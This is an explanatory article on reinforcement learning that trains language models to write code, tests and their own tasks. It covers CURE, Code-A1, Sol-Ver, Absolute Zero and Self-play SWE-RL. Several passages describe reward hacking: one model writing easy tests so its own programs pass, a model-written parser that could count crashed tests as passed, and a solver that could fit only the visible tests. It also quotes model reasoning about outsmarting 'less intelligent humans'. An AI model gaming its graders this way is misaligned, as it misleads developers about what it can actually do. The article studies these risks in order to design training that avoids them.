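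### Misreading the task twice

It's much harder to measure how often a model repeats a misreading when it can't see its earlier work. In the experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, tests written in a fresh session from the description still missed about 75 percent of the hard faults. Some of those tests presumably repeated the code's mistake, and others never used an input that exposed it, but the detection rate counts both as misses.

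Hamidi and colleagues come closer to isolating repeated misreadings. They took tests whose inputs exposed a fault, hid the code, and had a model write new assertions from the description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1 to 28.6 percent. The improvement appeared only in test suites that the researchers had selected by mutation testing, which favours tests that notice small deliberate changes to a program. Even with the code hidden, most of the faults that the inputs exposed went undetected. This still doesn't isolate repeated misreadings, because an assertion can be wrong in a different way from the code, in which case the test rejects both the faulty solution and the correct one. Measuring repetition directly would require counting how often the new assertion expects exactly the faulty program's output.

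Sion and April tested the effect of separate contexts and registered their hypotheses before the main runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. A second copy of the model, in a fresh context, wrote tests from the specifications before seeing the code, then added more after reading it. The researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services. The builder's tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults. The second copy's tests caught 90.6 percent when written from the specifications alone, and 95.4 percent with the later additions.

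This result can't settle the question, because the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs and there was no misreading for its tests to share. The tests did have gaps. For example, the builder correctly tied a payment's retry key to the user but never tested that, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the key to a single session. The fresh copy also raised questions about the specification that the builder's tests didn't cover, such as whether an empty retry key was valid. Raising such questions may be the most useful part of a second reading, because a person's answer can prevent a misreading from reaching the code or the tests.

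Weaker evidence suggests that misreadings recur when a specification leaves something unstated. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small, contrived experiments, designed by Claude itself, in which Claude reviewed buggy code from its own model family. It reliably found familiar kinds of bug but missed bugs that broke an unwritten convention, where the code looked correct to anyone who didn't know the convention. The four programs that shared one wrong reading of Chen and colleagues' loosely worded sorting problem fit this pattern.

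*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed faulty code by human programmers much more often than faulty code by models. If shared blind spots were the only factor, the tests should have missed models' errors more often. The paper attributes the result to models writing tests aimed at the mistakes models typically make. It also found that models' errors cluster tightly while human errors are widely spread, so a model's mistake that escapes the tests is likely to recur in many attempts.

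### How much of the accepted work is wrong

False acceptances matter more or less depending on how many attempts are wrong to begin with. Let w be the share of attempts that are wrong, a the share of correct attempts that the tests accept, and b the share of wrong attempts that they accept. Then

wrong share of accepted work = w × b ÷ (w × b + (1 − w) × a).

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, 300 of them wrong, and the tests accept 90 percent of the correct ones, or 630. If the tests also accept 5 percent of the wrong attempts, or 15, then 2.3 percent of the accepted attempts are wrong (15 of 645). If errors shared by the code and the tests raise the false acceptance rate to 40 percent, the tests accept 120 wrong attempts, and 16 percent of the accepted attempts are wrong (120 of 750).

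The odds that an accepted attempt is wrong are the original odds, w ÷ (1 − w), multiplied by b ÷ a. Tests therefore help only to the extent that they accept wrong work less often than correct work. If b stays the same, lowering a from 90 to 50 percent raises the share of accepted attempts that are wrong from 2.3 percent in the illustration to 4.1 percent. Among the older models that Huang and colleagues tested, only 52 percent of the HumanEval suites written from the description had no wrong expected output, so requiring solutions to pass every test would have rejected many correct ones.

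Weak test suites do little against hard faults, even when the tests are written before the code. If all the wrong attempts were as hard to catch as those in the 2026 experiment, and every undetected fault passed, 30 percent of accepted work would be wrong without any tests, 29 percent with tests written after the code, and 26 percent with tests written from the description. Most wrong solutions are easier to catch, so the real error rates with tests should be lower.

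The share of wrong attempts has a larger effect, as the table shows with a still at 90 percent.

| Attempts that are wrong | Wrong share of accepted work if tests accept 5% of wrong attempts | If tests accept 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 70% | 11% | 51% |
| 97% | 64% | 93% |

The last row matters for RL because developers accept tasks with solve rates that low. If 3 percent of attempts are right and 40 percent of the wrong ones pass the tests, the measured solve rate is about 41 percent. A developer who sees only that number would think the task is well suited to training, even though 93 percent of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

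## Training a code writer and a test writer together

In the pipelines described so far, a model wrote the tests once, and nobody trained it to write better ones. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use RL to improve test writing and code writing together, so that the tests can get harder as the programs get better. Test writing has plenty of room to improve. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the MBPP benchmark. The model's programs passed the benchmark's tests on 38.6 percent of the problems, but the benchmark's correct solutions passed only 18.6 percent of the test sets the model wrote.

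To train a test writer, a developer has to score its tests. A good test accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones, so the developer needs a way to tell which programs are correct. The methods differ mainly in where they get this information.

### How CURE scores a test

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, which trains one model to write both code and tests. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 programs and, in separate attempts given only the problem, 16 tests. CURE runs every program on all of these tests and on the ground-truth tests that came with the problem. The results form a matrix with a row for each program and a column for each test.

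A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. If it passes all of them, CURE treats it as correct, and otherwise as wrong. CURE then scores each model-written test:

- If the test accepts every correct program, its score is the number of wrong programs it rejects.
- If the test rejects any correct program, its score is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts.

(The printed formula multiplies over all the programs instead of only the correct ones, which would prevent any test from earning a positive score when a single program was wrong. The rule above follows the explanation that accompanies the formula.)

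Suppose the model writes four programs for the dates task. Two are correct, one subtracts the dates, and one counts both days but treats every month as having 30 days.

| Test | Two correct programs | Subtracts the dates | 30-day months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 March, expects 5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | +1 |
| 30 March to 2 April, expects 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail | +2 |
| 2 to 6 March, expects 4 | Fail | Pass | Fail | −1 |
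| 30 March to 2 April, expects 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass | −2 |

The correct test that crosses a month boundary scores highest because both wrong programs fail it. A test that every program passes scores zero, so the model gets no reward for writing easy tests.

These scores depend on the ground-truth tests sorting the programs correctly. If those tests also left out the last day, the program that subtracts the dates would be the only one counted as correct, and the four scores would become −3, −2, +3 and +2.

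### When adding tests makes the choice worse

The scoring rule comes from an analysis of how developers use model-written tests to choose among programs. They run several programs on m tests and keep the one that passes the most. Whether a correct program beats a wrong one depends on three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that a model-written test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
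- p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

In p_01 and p_00, the first digit describes the program and the second the test, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A correct program always passes a correct test and always fails a wrong one, so p_11 = 1 and p_10 = 0. The CURE researchers then define

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

The first term is the probability that a test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which puts the correct program ahead. The second term is the probability that a test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which puts the wrong program ahead. So μ is the average lead that the correct program gains per test.

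Their theorem is that, as the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program passes more tests approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive. The proof counts each test as +1, 0 or −1 for the correct program. If the tests are independent, the average of these counts converges to μ by the law of large numbers. When μ is positive, this probability is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). When μ is negative, it approaches 0, so adding tests makes the choice worse.

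Two invented cases show the difference:

- With p_u = 0.6, p_01 = 0.3 and p_00 = 0.1, μ = 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.38.
- With p_u = 0.4, p_01 = 0.6 and p_00 = 0.9, μ = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.38.

The table gives the probability that the correct program passes strictly more tests than the wrong one.

| | 1 test | 4 tests | 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.38 | 42% | 82% | 99% |
| μ = −0.38 | 16% | 10% | 2% |

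(The theorem's lower bound is loose. For μ = 0.38 and 16 tests, it guarantees only 25 percent.)

Rearranging the formula shows how accurate the tests have to be. μ is positive when

p_u > p_00 ÷ (1 − p_01 + p_00).

Only 12.5 percent of the tests need to be correct in the case with positive μ, compared with 69 percent in the case with negative μ. Most of the difference comes from p_00, the rate at which wrong programs pass wrong tests. If programs and tests have unrelated errors, p_00 is close to zero and a few correct tests are enough. If the wrong programs and the wrong tests share one misreading, as in the dates task, p_00 is 1. The program that subtracts the dates also fails every correct test, so p_01 is 0, and the developer needs more than half of the tests to be correct.

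The CURE paper reports these rates after 100 training steps on a 14-billion-parameter model. With its scoring rule, p_01 was 36.5 percent and p_00 was 9.1 percent. With a simpler rule, which gives 1 to any test that accepts all the correct programs and 0 to the rest, they were 42.2 and 14.7 percent. At the lower rates, tests help as long as at least about one in eight is correct. However, these rates are averages over many problems, so μ can be well above zero on average but negative on the problems that the model tends to misread. On those problems, adding tests makes it more likely that the wrong program is picked.

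Lin and colleagues sampled several programs from Llama 3.1 8B for each MBPP problem and used the model's own tests to choose among them. The share of problems solved fell to 35.0 percent, from 38.6 percent with greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely next word. Part of the drop may come from sampling the candidates randomly rather than from using the tests to choose among them.

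### What CURE gains and what it needs

CURE trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 4,500 contest problems. On average over both models and five benchmarks, training raised the share of their tests that were correct by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems they solved in one attempt by 5.3 points. When the models chose among 16 of their own programs using 16 of their own tests, training raised the share solved by 9.0 points.

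Test accuracy can improve much faster than coding ability. On Codeforces problems, the larger model's tests went from 20.7 to 82.3 percent correct, while its one-attempt solve rate went from 7.3 to 12.1 percent. The model can write a correct test for a problem it can't solve because it chooses the input. It is prompted to pick an input it can reliably handle, and to change the input if it is unsure of the output. This presumably favours small inputs, which may not expose programs that fail only on large ones.

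As its paper says, CURE uses no ground-truth code, but it does use ground-truth tests. These tests decide each program's reward and which programs count as correct when CURE scores a test. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between code and tests. Good tests are often harder to find than good solutions, so training data isn't necessarily easier to get for a method that needs tests instead of code.

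One CURE experiment comes closer to training without labels. The researchers used tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model, already trained with CURE, as the only reward for training a separate 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests, and the researchers propose dropping labelled data altogether as a next step. But the test writer had already learned from ground-truth tests, and it was not the model being trained. The experiment shows that a well-trained test writer can replace labels, but not that a model could start without any.

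### Reference solutions instead of tests

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which needs a reference solution for each problem but no ground-truth tests, the reverse of CURE's requirements. UTRL trains two models in turn, one that writes tests and one that writes programs, and neither sees the other's work while writing.

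A test is valid if the reference solution passes it. The test writer's reward combines the share of the code writer's programs that fail at least one valid test with the share of tests that are valid. In an example from Lee and colleagues, three of five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, so the first share is 0.67 and the second is 0.6, provided the suite meets a minimum length. Without that minimum, a suite with a single trivial test would score 1 on the second share, so when a suite is shorter, the method divides the number of valid tests by the minimum instead. With a minimum of ten, the single-test suite would score 0.1.

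The code writer's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. UTRL excludes invalid tests, so a wrong expected output can't penalise a correct program.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and used the tests it wrote to choose among programs for competitive-programming problems. This raised accuracy 3.1 times as much as using the untrained model's tests did. They also report that the trained model wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, and that the code writer did about as well as one trained on ground-truth tests.

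*ATGen* (2025) relies more on outside sources. It trains a test writer against faulty programs that GPT-4o-mini writes, and uses a reference solution to check each expected output and human-written tests to confirm that the programs are faulty.

### Collusion between the two roles

In CURE, model-written tests never affect a program's reward, so the model can't earn more as a code writer by writing easier tests. If programs instead earn reward for passing tests that the same model wrote, the model can collude with itself by writing easy tests, giving up some reward as a test writer to earn more as a code writer.

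The scoring formulas from Code-A1, a method from March 2026, show how this could happen. Leaving out its record of past failures, a program earns P, the share of new tests it passes. A test suite earns ½V + ½(1 − P), where V is the share of its tests that are valid. If one model received both rewards, its total would be

P + ½V + ½(1 − P) = ½ + ½V + ½P.

The total rises with P, so the model does best when its tests are valid and its programs pass all of them. If the model sees the code, it can do this easily by picking inputs that the program obviously handles. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever raises the total.

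The incentive to collude is weaker if training scores each role separately. A group-relative rule like GRPO compares a test suite only with other suites for the same problem, and ranks an easy suite below a hard one. Whether collusion occurs in practice therefore depends on how the training loop assigns credit. Code-A1, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from CURE's), treats collusion as the main weakness of using one model, but it doesn't measure collusion because the study didn't train a single model that could see its own code.

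The two usual remedies are to hide the code from the test writer or to train two models with opposed rewards. Hiding the code keeps the test writer from tailoring an easy test to the program, but also from targeting the program's particular bugs. With opposed rewards, the test writer gains nothing when the code writer succeeds.

### Two opposed models in Code-A1

Code-A1 uses separate models and lets the test writer see the code. Both models start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each round of training has four steps:

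1. The code model writes eight programs for a question.
2. The test model reads the question and one of the programs, and writes eight suites of five tests aimed at that program. It does this for each program.
3. Code-A1 runs each test's input through a reference solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat, and corrects any expected output that differs from what the reference solution returns.
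4. Each program runs on the corrected new tests and on stored tests that earlier programs failed.

The stored tests form a "Mistake Book". For each question, it keeps the tests that programs have failed, with a count for each one. The count goes up when a program fails the test and down when one passes it, and the test is removed when its count reaches zero.

Let H be the share of stored tests that a program passes, and N the share of new tests. Then

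program's reward = (H + N) ÷ 2

test suite's reward = ½V + ½ × (H − N + 1) ÷ 2.

The test model earns more when the new tests are harder than the stored ones. A test that had to be corrected still lowers V, so the test model is rewarded for getting the output right itself. For example, if a program passes 80 percent of the stored tests and 40 percent of the new ones, and four of the five new tests were valid as written, the program earns 0.6 and the suite earns 0.75. If the program had passed 90 percent of the new tests, the suite would have earned about 0.63.

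The researchers compared Code-A1 with training on the fixed tests that came with the questions, and with self-play, in which one model filled both roles and wrote its tests without seeing the code. The table shows average scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Model size | Before training | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
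| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scores between 0.35 and 1.01 points higher than training on fixed tests, but the paper reports no error bars. With the largest model, all three methods are within 0.35 points of each other. These results suggest that model-written tests, corrected using a reference solution, are about as good for training as fixed tests, but they are only weak evidence that model-written tests are better.

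When the researchers hid the code from the test model in the smallest system, the code model's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00, lower than with self-play. Removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78. In another variant, the test model wrote only inputs and the reference solution supplied every output. The code model's average barely changed, at 56.59, but the share of the test model's tests that were correct on a separate benchmark fell from about 27 to 11 percent.

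One example shows how seeing the code helps the test model. The task was to find all unique triplets in a list that add up to a target. The code model's program passed every fixed test, but it returned the same triplet more than once when the list contained enough repeated numbers. By the end of training, the test model was writing inputs that expose the bug, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Even when a separate model writes the tests, it can still copy the code's mistakes into its expected outputs. Code-A1 solves this by using the reference solution to replace any output copied in this way. This correction matters because only about 37 percent of the best test model's tests were correct on the separate benchmark, even after training.

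### Who wrote the reference solutions

*Code-A1* describes the fixed tests as human-annotated and the reference solutions as ground truth, but both come from the KodCode dataset, and GPT-4o wrote them. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which compares training data for reasoning models, lists KodCode as "fully synthetic".

The comparison with fixed tests is therefore between two sets of model-written tests, and it doesn't show how Code-A1 would compare with tests that people wrote. The researchers also trained the smallest code model on fixed tests from other sources. Its average score rose from 51.21 to 55.40 with tests from the untrained test model, 56.23 with GPT-4o's tests, and 56.75 with tests from the trained test model. Even the weakest source produced about three quarters of the best gain. The claim that Code-A1's tests can replace expensive human annotation rests on the half-point difference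 between its tests and GPT-4o's.

The reference solutions matter more, because they can override a correct test. Suppose GPT-4o's solution to the dates task subtracts the dates. The test model interprets the question correctly and writes a test for 2 to 6 March with an expected output of 5. The reference solution returns 4, so Code-A1 marks the test as invalid and changes the expected output to 4. Correct programs now fail, and programs that subtract the dates pass. Training then pushes both models towards GPT-4o's misreading. The dataset's own tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because they agree with GPT-4o's solution.

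How often this happens is unknown. Benchmark scores rose, so GPT-4o's solutions were probably right on most questions. But Code-A1 used only the questions that the dataset labels as hard, and GPT-4o probably errs more often on these than on the benchmark problems that Xu and colleagues checked.

In Code-A1, small models thus learn from a stronger one, GPT-4o, whose interpretation of each question is treated as correct. This can still catch many of the small models' errors, since GPT-4o doesn't make all the same mistakes. The method is less useful to a developer training the strongest model available, who would have to get the reference solutions from people or from the model itself.

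### Training on agreement alone

Two methods try to train without any outside judgement of correctness. One is Sol-Ver, by Lin and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 103,000 problems, basing their ideas on snippets of open-source code and their formats on the training sets of existing benchmarks. For each problem, the same model wrote several programs and a set of tests. It chose the test inputs, then predicted the outputs by reasoning step by step and taking a majority vote among its answers.

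If at least one program passed all the tests, Lin and colleagues assumed that both the program and the tests were correct. This happened for 45 percent of the examples in the first round. They fine-tuned the model on the passing programs and their tests, then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rejected programs were those that failed the agreed tests, and the rejected tests were those whose expected outputs lost the vote. Lin and colleagues repeated the process three times.

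They also chose tests with varied expected outputs, because if every test for a problem expects the same answer, such as "True", a program that always returns "True" passes them all.

| Measure | MBPP before | MBPP after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 38.6% | 41.0% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| Expected outputs that were right | 42.7% | 51.8% | 20.1% | 41.5% |
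| Wrong programs that the tests accepted | 12.8% | 9.6% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

(The 17.49 percent improvement in test generation that the abstract gives matches the average relative fall in wrong programs accepted, not the rise in correct outputs.)

The model achieved these gains by training on agreement between its own programs and tests. On LiveCodeBench, however, its expected outputs were right twice as often after training, while the false acceptance rate fell by only a tenth. Some wrong programs may have passed because the tests were too easy. Others may have passed because the program and the tests were wrong in the same way, which training on agreement can't correct. The wrong programs came from the same Llama model before training, so they contain the kind of errors its tests most need to catch.

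*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its RL reward on agreement between programs and tests. One model writes programs and tests for each problem, and ZeroCoder runs every program on every test, as CURE does. It has no ground-truth tests to sort the programs, so it uses a selection rule such as CodeT to pick a group that appears to be correct. Programs in that group earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.

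A test earns a reward of 1 if a randomly chosen program from the selected group passes it. On its own, this would reward a test that accepts every program, so ZeroCoder adds a bonus for telling the chosen program apart from slightly altered copies. The weight on this bonus rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, because the model first has to learn to write valid tests.

If four of seven programs for the dates task subtract the dates, as in the earlier CodeT example, ZeroCoder with CodeT would reward those four and give nothing to the two correct ones. The bonus for catching altered copies wouldn't help, because it measures how precisely a test matches the selected program, even if that program is wrong.

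Fan and colleagues find that agreement between programs and tests becomes a less reliable guide as training proceeds. Each selection rule makes fixed assumptions about how often programs and tests are right, and these assumptions stop fitting as the model changes, which they call selector drift. To correct for it, they adjust the rule during training using as few as ten problems with known answers. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training without any labels raised the coding score by 14.5 percent relative to the starting score. With the labelled problems, the gain was 21.6 percent, which they describe as competitive with training on ground truth.

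The table lists what each method takes from outside the models in training.

| Method | Who writes programs and tests | What decides correctness | Source of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | One model | Ground-truth tests | Existing contest problems |
| UTRL | Two models | Reference solutions | Existing problems with solutions |
| *ATGen* | A test writer, against GPT-4o-mini's programs | Reference solutions and human-written tests | Existing contest problems |
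| Code-A1 | Two models | GPT-4o's solutions | *KodCode*, mostly model-written |
| Sol-Ver | One model | Agreement between programs and tests | The same model, from open-source snippets and benchmark formats |
| ZeroCoder | One model | Agreement, with ten labelled problems in one version | An existing set of problems |

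## Models that set their own problems: proposer and solver

The methods in the previous section rewarded only programs and tests, and most took their problems from existing collections. Asymmetric self-play also rewards writing the problems. A proposer sets tasks, a solver attempts them, and the proposer earns the most reward for tasks that the solver completes only some of the time. One model can play both roles.

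### From robots to language models

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the two roles Alice and Bob. Their agents moved through simulated mazes and similar environments. Alice set a task by doing it, for example by opening a door and switching on a light. Bob then had to undo the changes, or start from the same place and repeat them. If Alice took t_A steps and Bob took t_B, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

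Bob's reward = −t_B

Alice's reward = t_B − t_A, or 0 if that is negative.

If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left in the episode. In an episode of 80 steps, Alice earns 75 − 5 = 70 for a 5-step task that Bob fails, but only 50 − 30 = 20 for a 30-step one. Alice therefore earns the most by setting the simplest task that Bob can't do, so the tasks get harder as Bob improves.

In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar game to train a simulated robot arm. Alice rearranged objects on a table, Bob had to reproduce the arrangement, and Alice earned 5 points when Bob failed. After practising only on Alice's goals, Bob could stack blocks and set a table. Every goal was achievable because Alice had just achieved it, and when Bob failed, Alice's movements could serve as a demonstration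 for training.

A language model can write a problem without solving it, so its problems don't come with a guaranteed correct answer. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) addressed this by having models write each problem as a short Python program that checks proposed solutions. For example, the solution to one puzzle is a number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added to it. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.7 billion parameters on a million puzzles and solutions from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. With 100 attempts per puzzle, the model solved 7.5 percent of human-written test puzzles before fine-tuning, 21.5 percent after fine-tuning on unchecked solutions, and 38.2 percent after fine-tuning on solutions that Python had checked.

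Their models earned no reward for writing good puzzles. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) added a proposer to RL for chatbots but scored the answers with a reward model, which Zhao and colleagues consider too unreliable for reasoning tasks.

### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, combines a rewarded proposer with answers from the Python interpreter. Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the model writes a program that takes the day numbers of two dates in the same month and subtracts the first from the last. For the input (2, 6), Python returns 4. The same program can produce three types of task:

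- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input (2, 6) and must predict the output, 4.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output 4 and must find an input. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so (10, 14) is as good as (2, 6).
- In induction, the solver sees half of a set of input–output pairs, with a short message about the program. It must write a program that reproduces all the pairs, including the hidden ones.

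Subtracting the dates isn't a mistake here, because the question is only what this program returns. The only English is the message in induction tasks, and Zhao and colleagues don't check it. If the model wrote that the program counts both the start and end days, the message would be wrong, but the solver could still work out the rule from the examples.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model sees six earlier examples and writes a new program and input that differ from them. The first examples grow from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For induction, the model instead takes an existing program and writes new inputs and the message.
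2. Python runs the program. The method discards programs that crash, use forbidden modules such as the random number generator, or return different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the tasks, and Python compares its answers with the recorded outputs or runs them to see whether they work.
4. Training updates the model on its rewards from both roles. It calculates advantages much as GRPO does, but compares each attempt with others of the same role and task type.

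The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score a task, the method estimates the solve rate s from eight attempts:

proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

An invalid proposal gets −1.

The table shows average benchmark scores for models with 7 billion parameters. Open-Reasoner-Zero had the highest overall average among the models trained on human-curated problems.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
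|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 with ordinary instruction training | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

These results date from 2025, and the models are weak by current standards. The improvement in mathematics from practice on short Python programs is notable, but the starting model had not yet received instruction training, and ordinary instruction training had already raised a related model to 37.0. Some benchmarks are also very small. The rise from 6.7 to 20.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, means six correct answers out of 30 instead of two. With Llama 3.1 8B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points overall, less than the 4.5 gained from training on human-curated mathematics problems.

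The Llama model also occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward does not discourage such reasoning, because Python checks only the answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training still needs oversight.

### Self-play on real codebases

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to Absolute Zero on the grounds that a person who could only use a Python interpreter would learn a lot about Python but little about how real software works. Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, starts from real code repositories instead. The team, mostly at Meta, released the work in December 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

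The method starts with a working copy of a repository with its dependencies installed, but no issue descriptions, test commands or list of tests. The same model adds a bug as the injector and repairs it as the solver. For each bug, the injector submits five files.

| File | What it does | What comes from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Bug patch | Breaks the code | The code that it removes, or the old version that it restores |
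| Test-weakening patch | Deletes or loosens tests that expose the bug | The tests that it changes |
| List of test files | Selects the tests that decide success | The test files themselves |
| Test script | Runs the selected tests | Nothing: the model writes it |
| Test parser | Turns the output into "passed" or "failed" for each test | Nothing: the model writes it |

Suppose a repository has a function that counts the days from one date to another, including both, and a test that expects 5 for 2 to 6 March. The injector removes the code that adds the last day, so the function returns 4 and the test fails. The injector then deletes the test, which hides the bug.

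The method shows the solver what to fix by reversing the patch that weakened the tests, so the deleted test appears as an added one. The solver sees this reversed patch with a message saying that someone is improving the test suite and the code doesn't pass yet. It works on a copy of the project without the version history, so it can't look up the original code there. Before grading, the method restores the original test files, so editing the tests doesn't help. It then runs the script and parser, and the solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

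The project's developers set the expected output of 5. If the solver wrongly assumes the function leaves out the last day, its repair returns 4 and fails. The injector can choose which tests count, but it can't invent their expected outputs, because the listed test files must exist in the original repository.

Before the solver sees a bug, the method runs several other checks:

- On the original code, the script and parser must report at least a minimum number of passing tests.
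- The bug patch must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- The weakening patch must hide at least some of the failures.
- Every changed file must contribute to the bug. The method restores each file separately and requires at least one failing test to pass again.

The last check removes pointless edits, but it also rejects any bug where two files must be repaired together before a single test recovers.

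The checks don't fully verify the script and parser, so the model still has some control over its own grading. For example, a parser that recorded crashed tests as passed could pass the checks if the injected bug caused only ordinary failures. The solver could then earn reward for a repair that makes tests crash.

The method can also turn failed repairs into new tasks. Suppose the solver adds the missing day only when the two dates differ, so a stay from 1 May to 1 May still counts as 0 days. The method can apply this failed repair on top of the original bug and ask the solver to fix the result. These higher-order bugs, as Wei and colleagues call them, resemble the mistakes that developers make, whereas many injected bugs are just missing code. The method adds only one such layer, to avoid repeating existing bugs.

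Wei and colleagues also tried having the model describe its bugs in English, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense or were all alike. Using tests instead avoids these problems and the risk that the model misdescribes its own bug. But the solver sees all the tests that will grade it and could write code that satisfies only them. Wei and colleagues did not see the solver do this, but they suggest hiding some tests in future.

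### How the reward sets difficulty

The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, which usually comes from eight attempts:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks;
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 1 − 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.775, the highest possible. With four successes it is 0.1, and with five or more it is negative. For valid tasks, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so both rewards are highest at the same difficulty.

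The injector can't choose the exact number of successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward over many such bugs is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78% | −0.46 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 90% | Almost 0 | −0.62 |

The injector's average reward peaks when the solver's chance of success is about 26 percent (Wei and colleagues put it at around 20 percent). Some developers accept tasks with a solve rate of 2 to 3 percent, but the solver usually fails all eight attempts at such tasks, so they look impossible and the reward steers the injector away from them.

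Rewarding difficulty has made little difference. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the injector only for passing the checks, the results were almost as good. They think a single noisy number is too little for the injector to learn from, and the average reward barely changes between success chances of 20 and 35 percent. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Using a fixed prompt instead of earlier examples lowered it to 43.8.

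A low solve rate can also mean that the expected answer is wrong. Suppose a proposer writes the dates task in English and bases the expected outputs on the misreading. Seven of the solver's eight attempts correctly count both days and fail, while the one that repeats the misreading passes. With a solve rate of 1/8, the proposer earns the maximum reward of 0.775 under Wei and colleagues' formula, and training reinforces both the faulty task and the faulty solution. Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL largely avoid this because the proposer doesn't supply the expected outputs.

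In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue that a proposer's solution deserves no more trust than the solver's, since both roles usually start from the same model. For coding, however, they let the proposer write five tests and reward it when the solver's program passes some but not all of them. When the solver's program is correct, the proposer therefore gets a reward of 1 if one expected output is wrong and 0 if all five are right. Even so, the model's score on Codeforces problems rose from 32.0 to 39.1 percent.

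Even a hard task with a correct answer may teach the model little. *GASP* (2026) therefore directs the proposer towards real coding questions that the model can't yet solve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that rewarding the proposer only for the solver's performance made its tasks worse over long runs.

### What self-play SWE-RL gained

Wei and colleagues trained Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, starting from a version that had not yet had RL. They tested it on two benchmarks of real software issues described in English, giving it one attempt at each issue. The share it resolved rose by 10.4 percentage points on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmarks have their own tests, so mistakes in the injector's scripts can't inflate these figures.

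They also trained a baseline with the same settings and repositories, but on human-written or human-curated issue descriptions, with the tests and commands for checking each repair. Self-play outperformed this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training, although its solver had never practised on English issue descriptions. Wei and colleagues conclude that self-generated tasks are a richer source of learning than human-engineered data.

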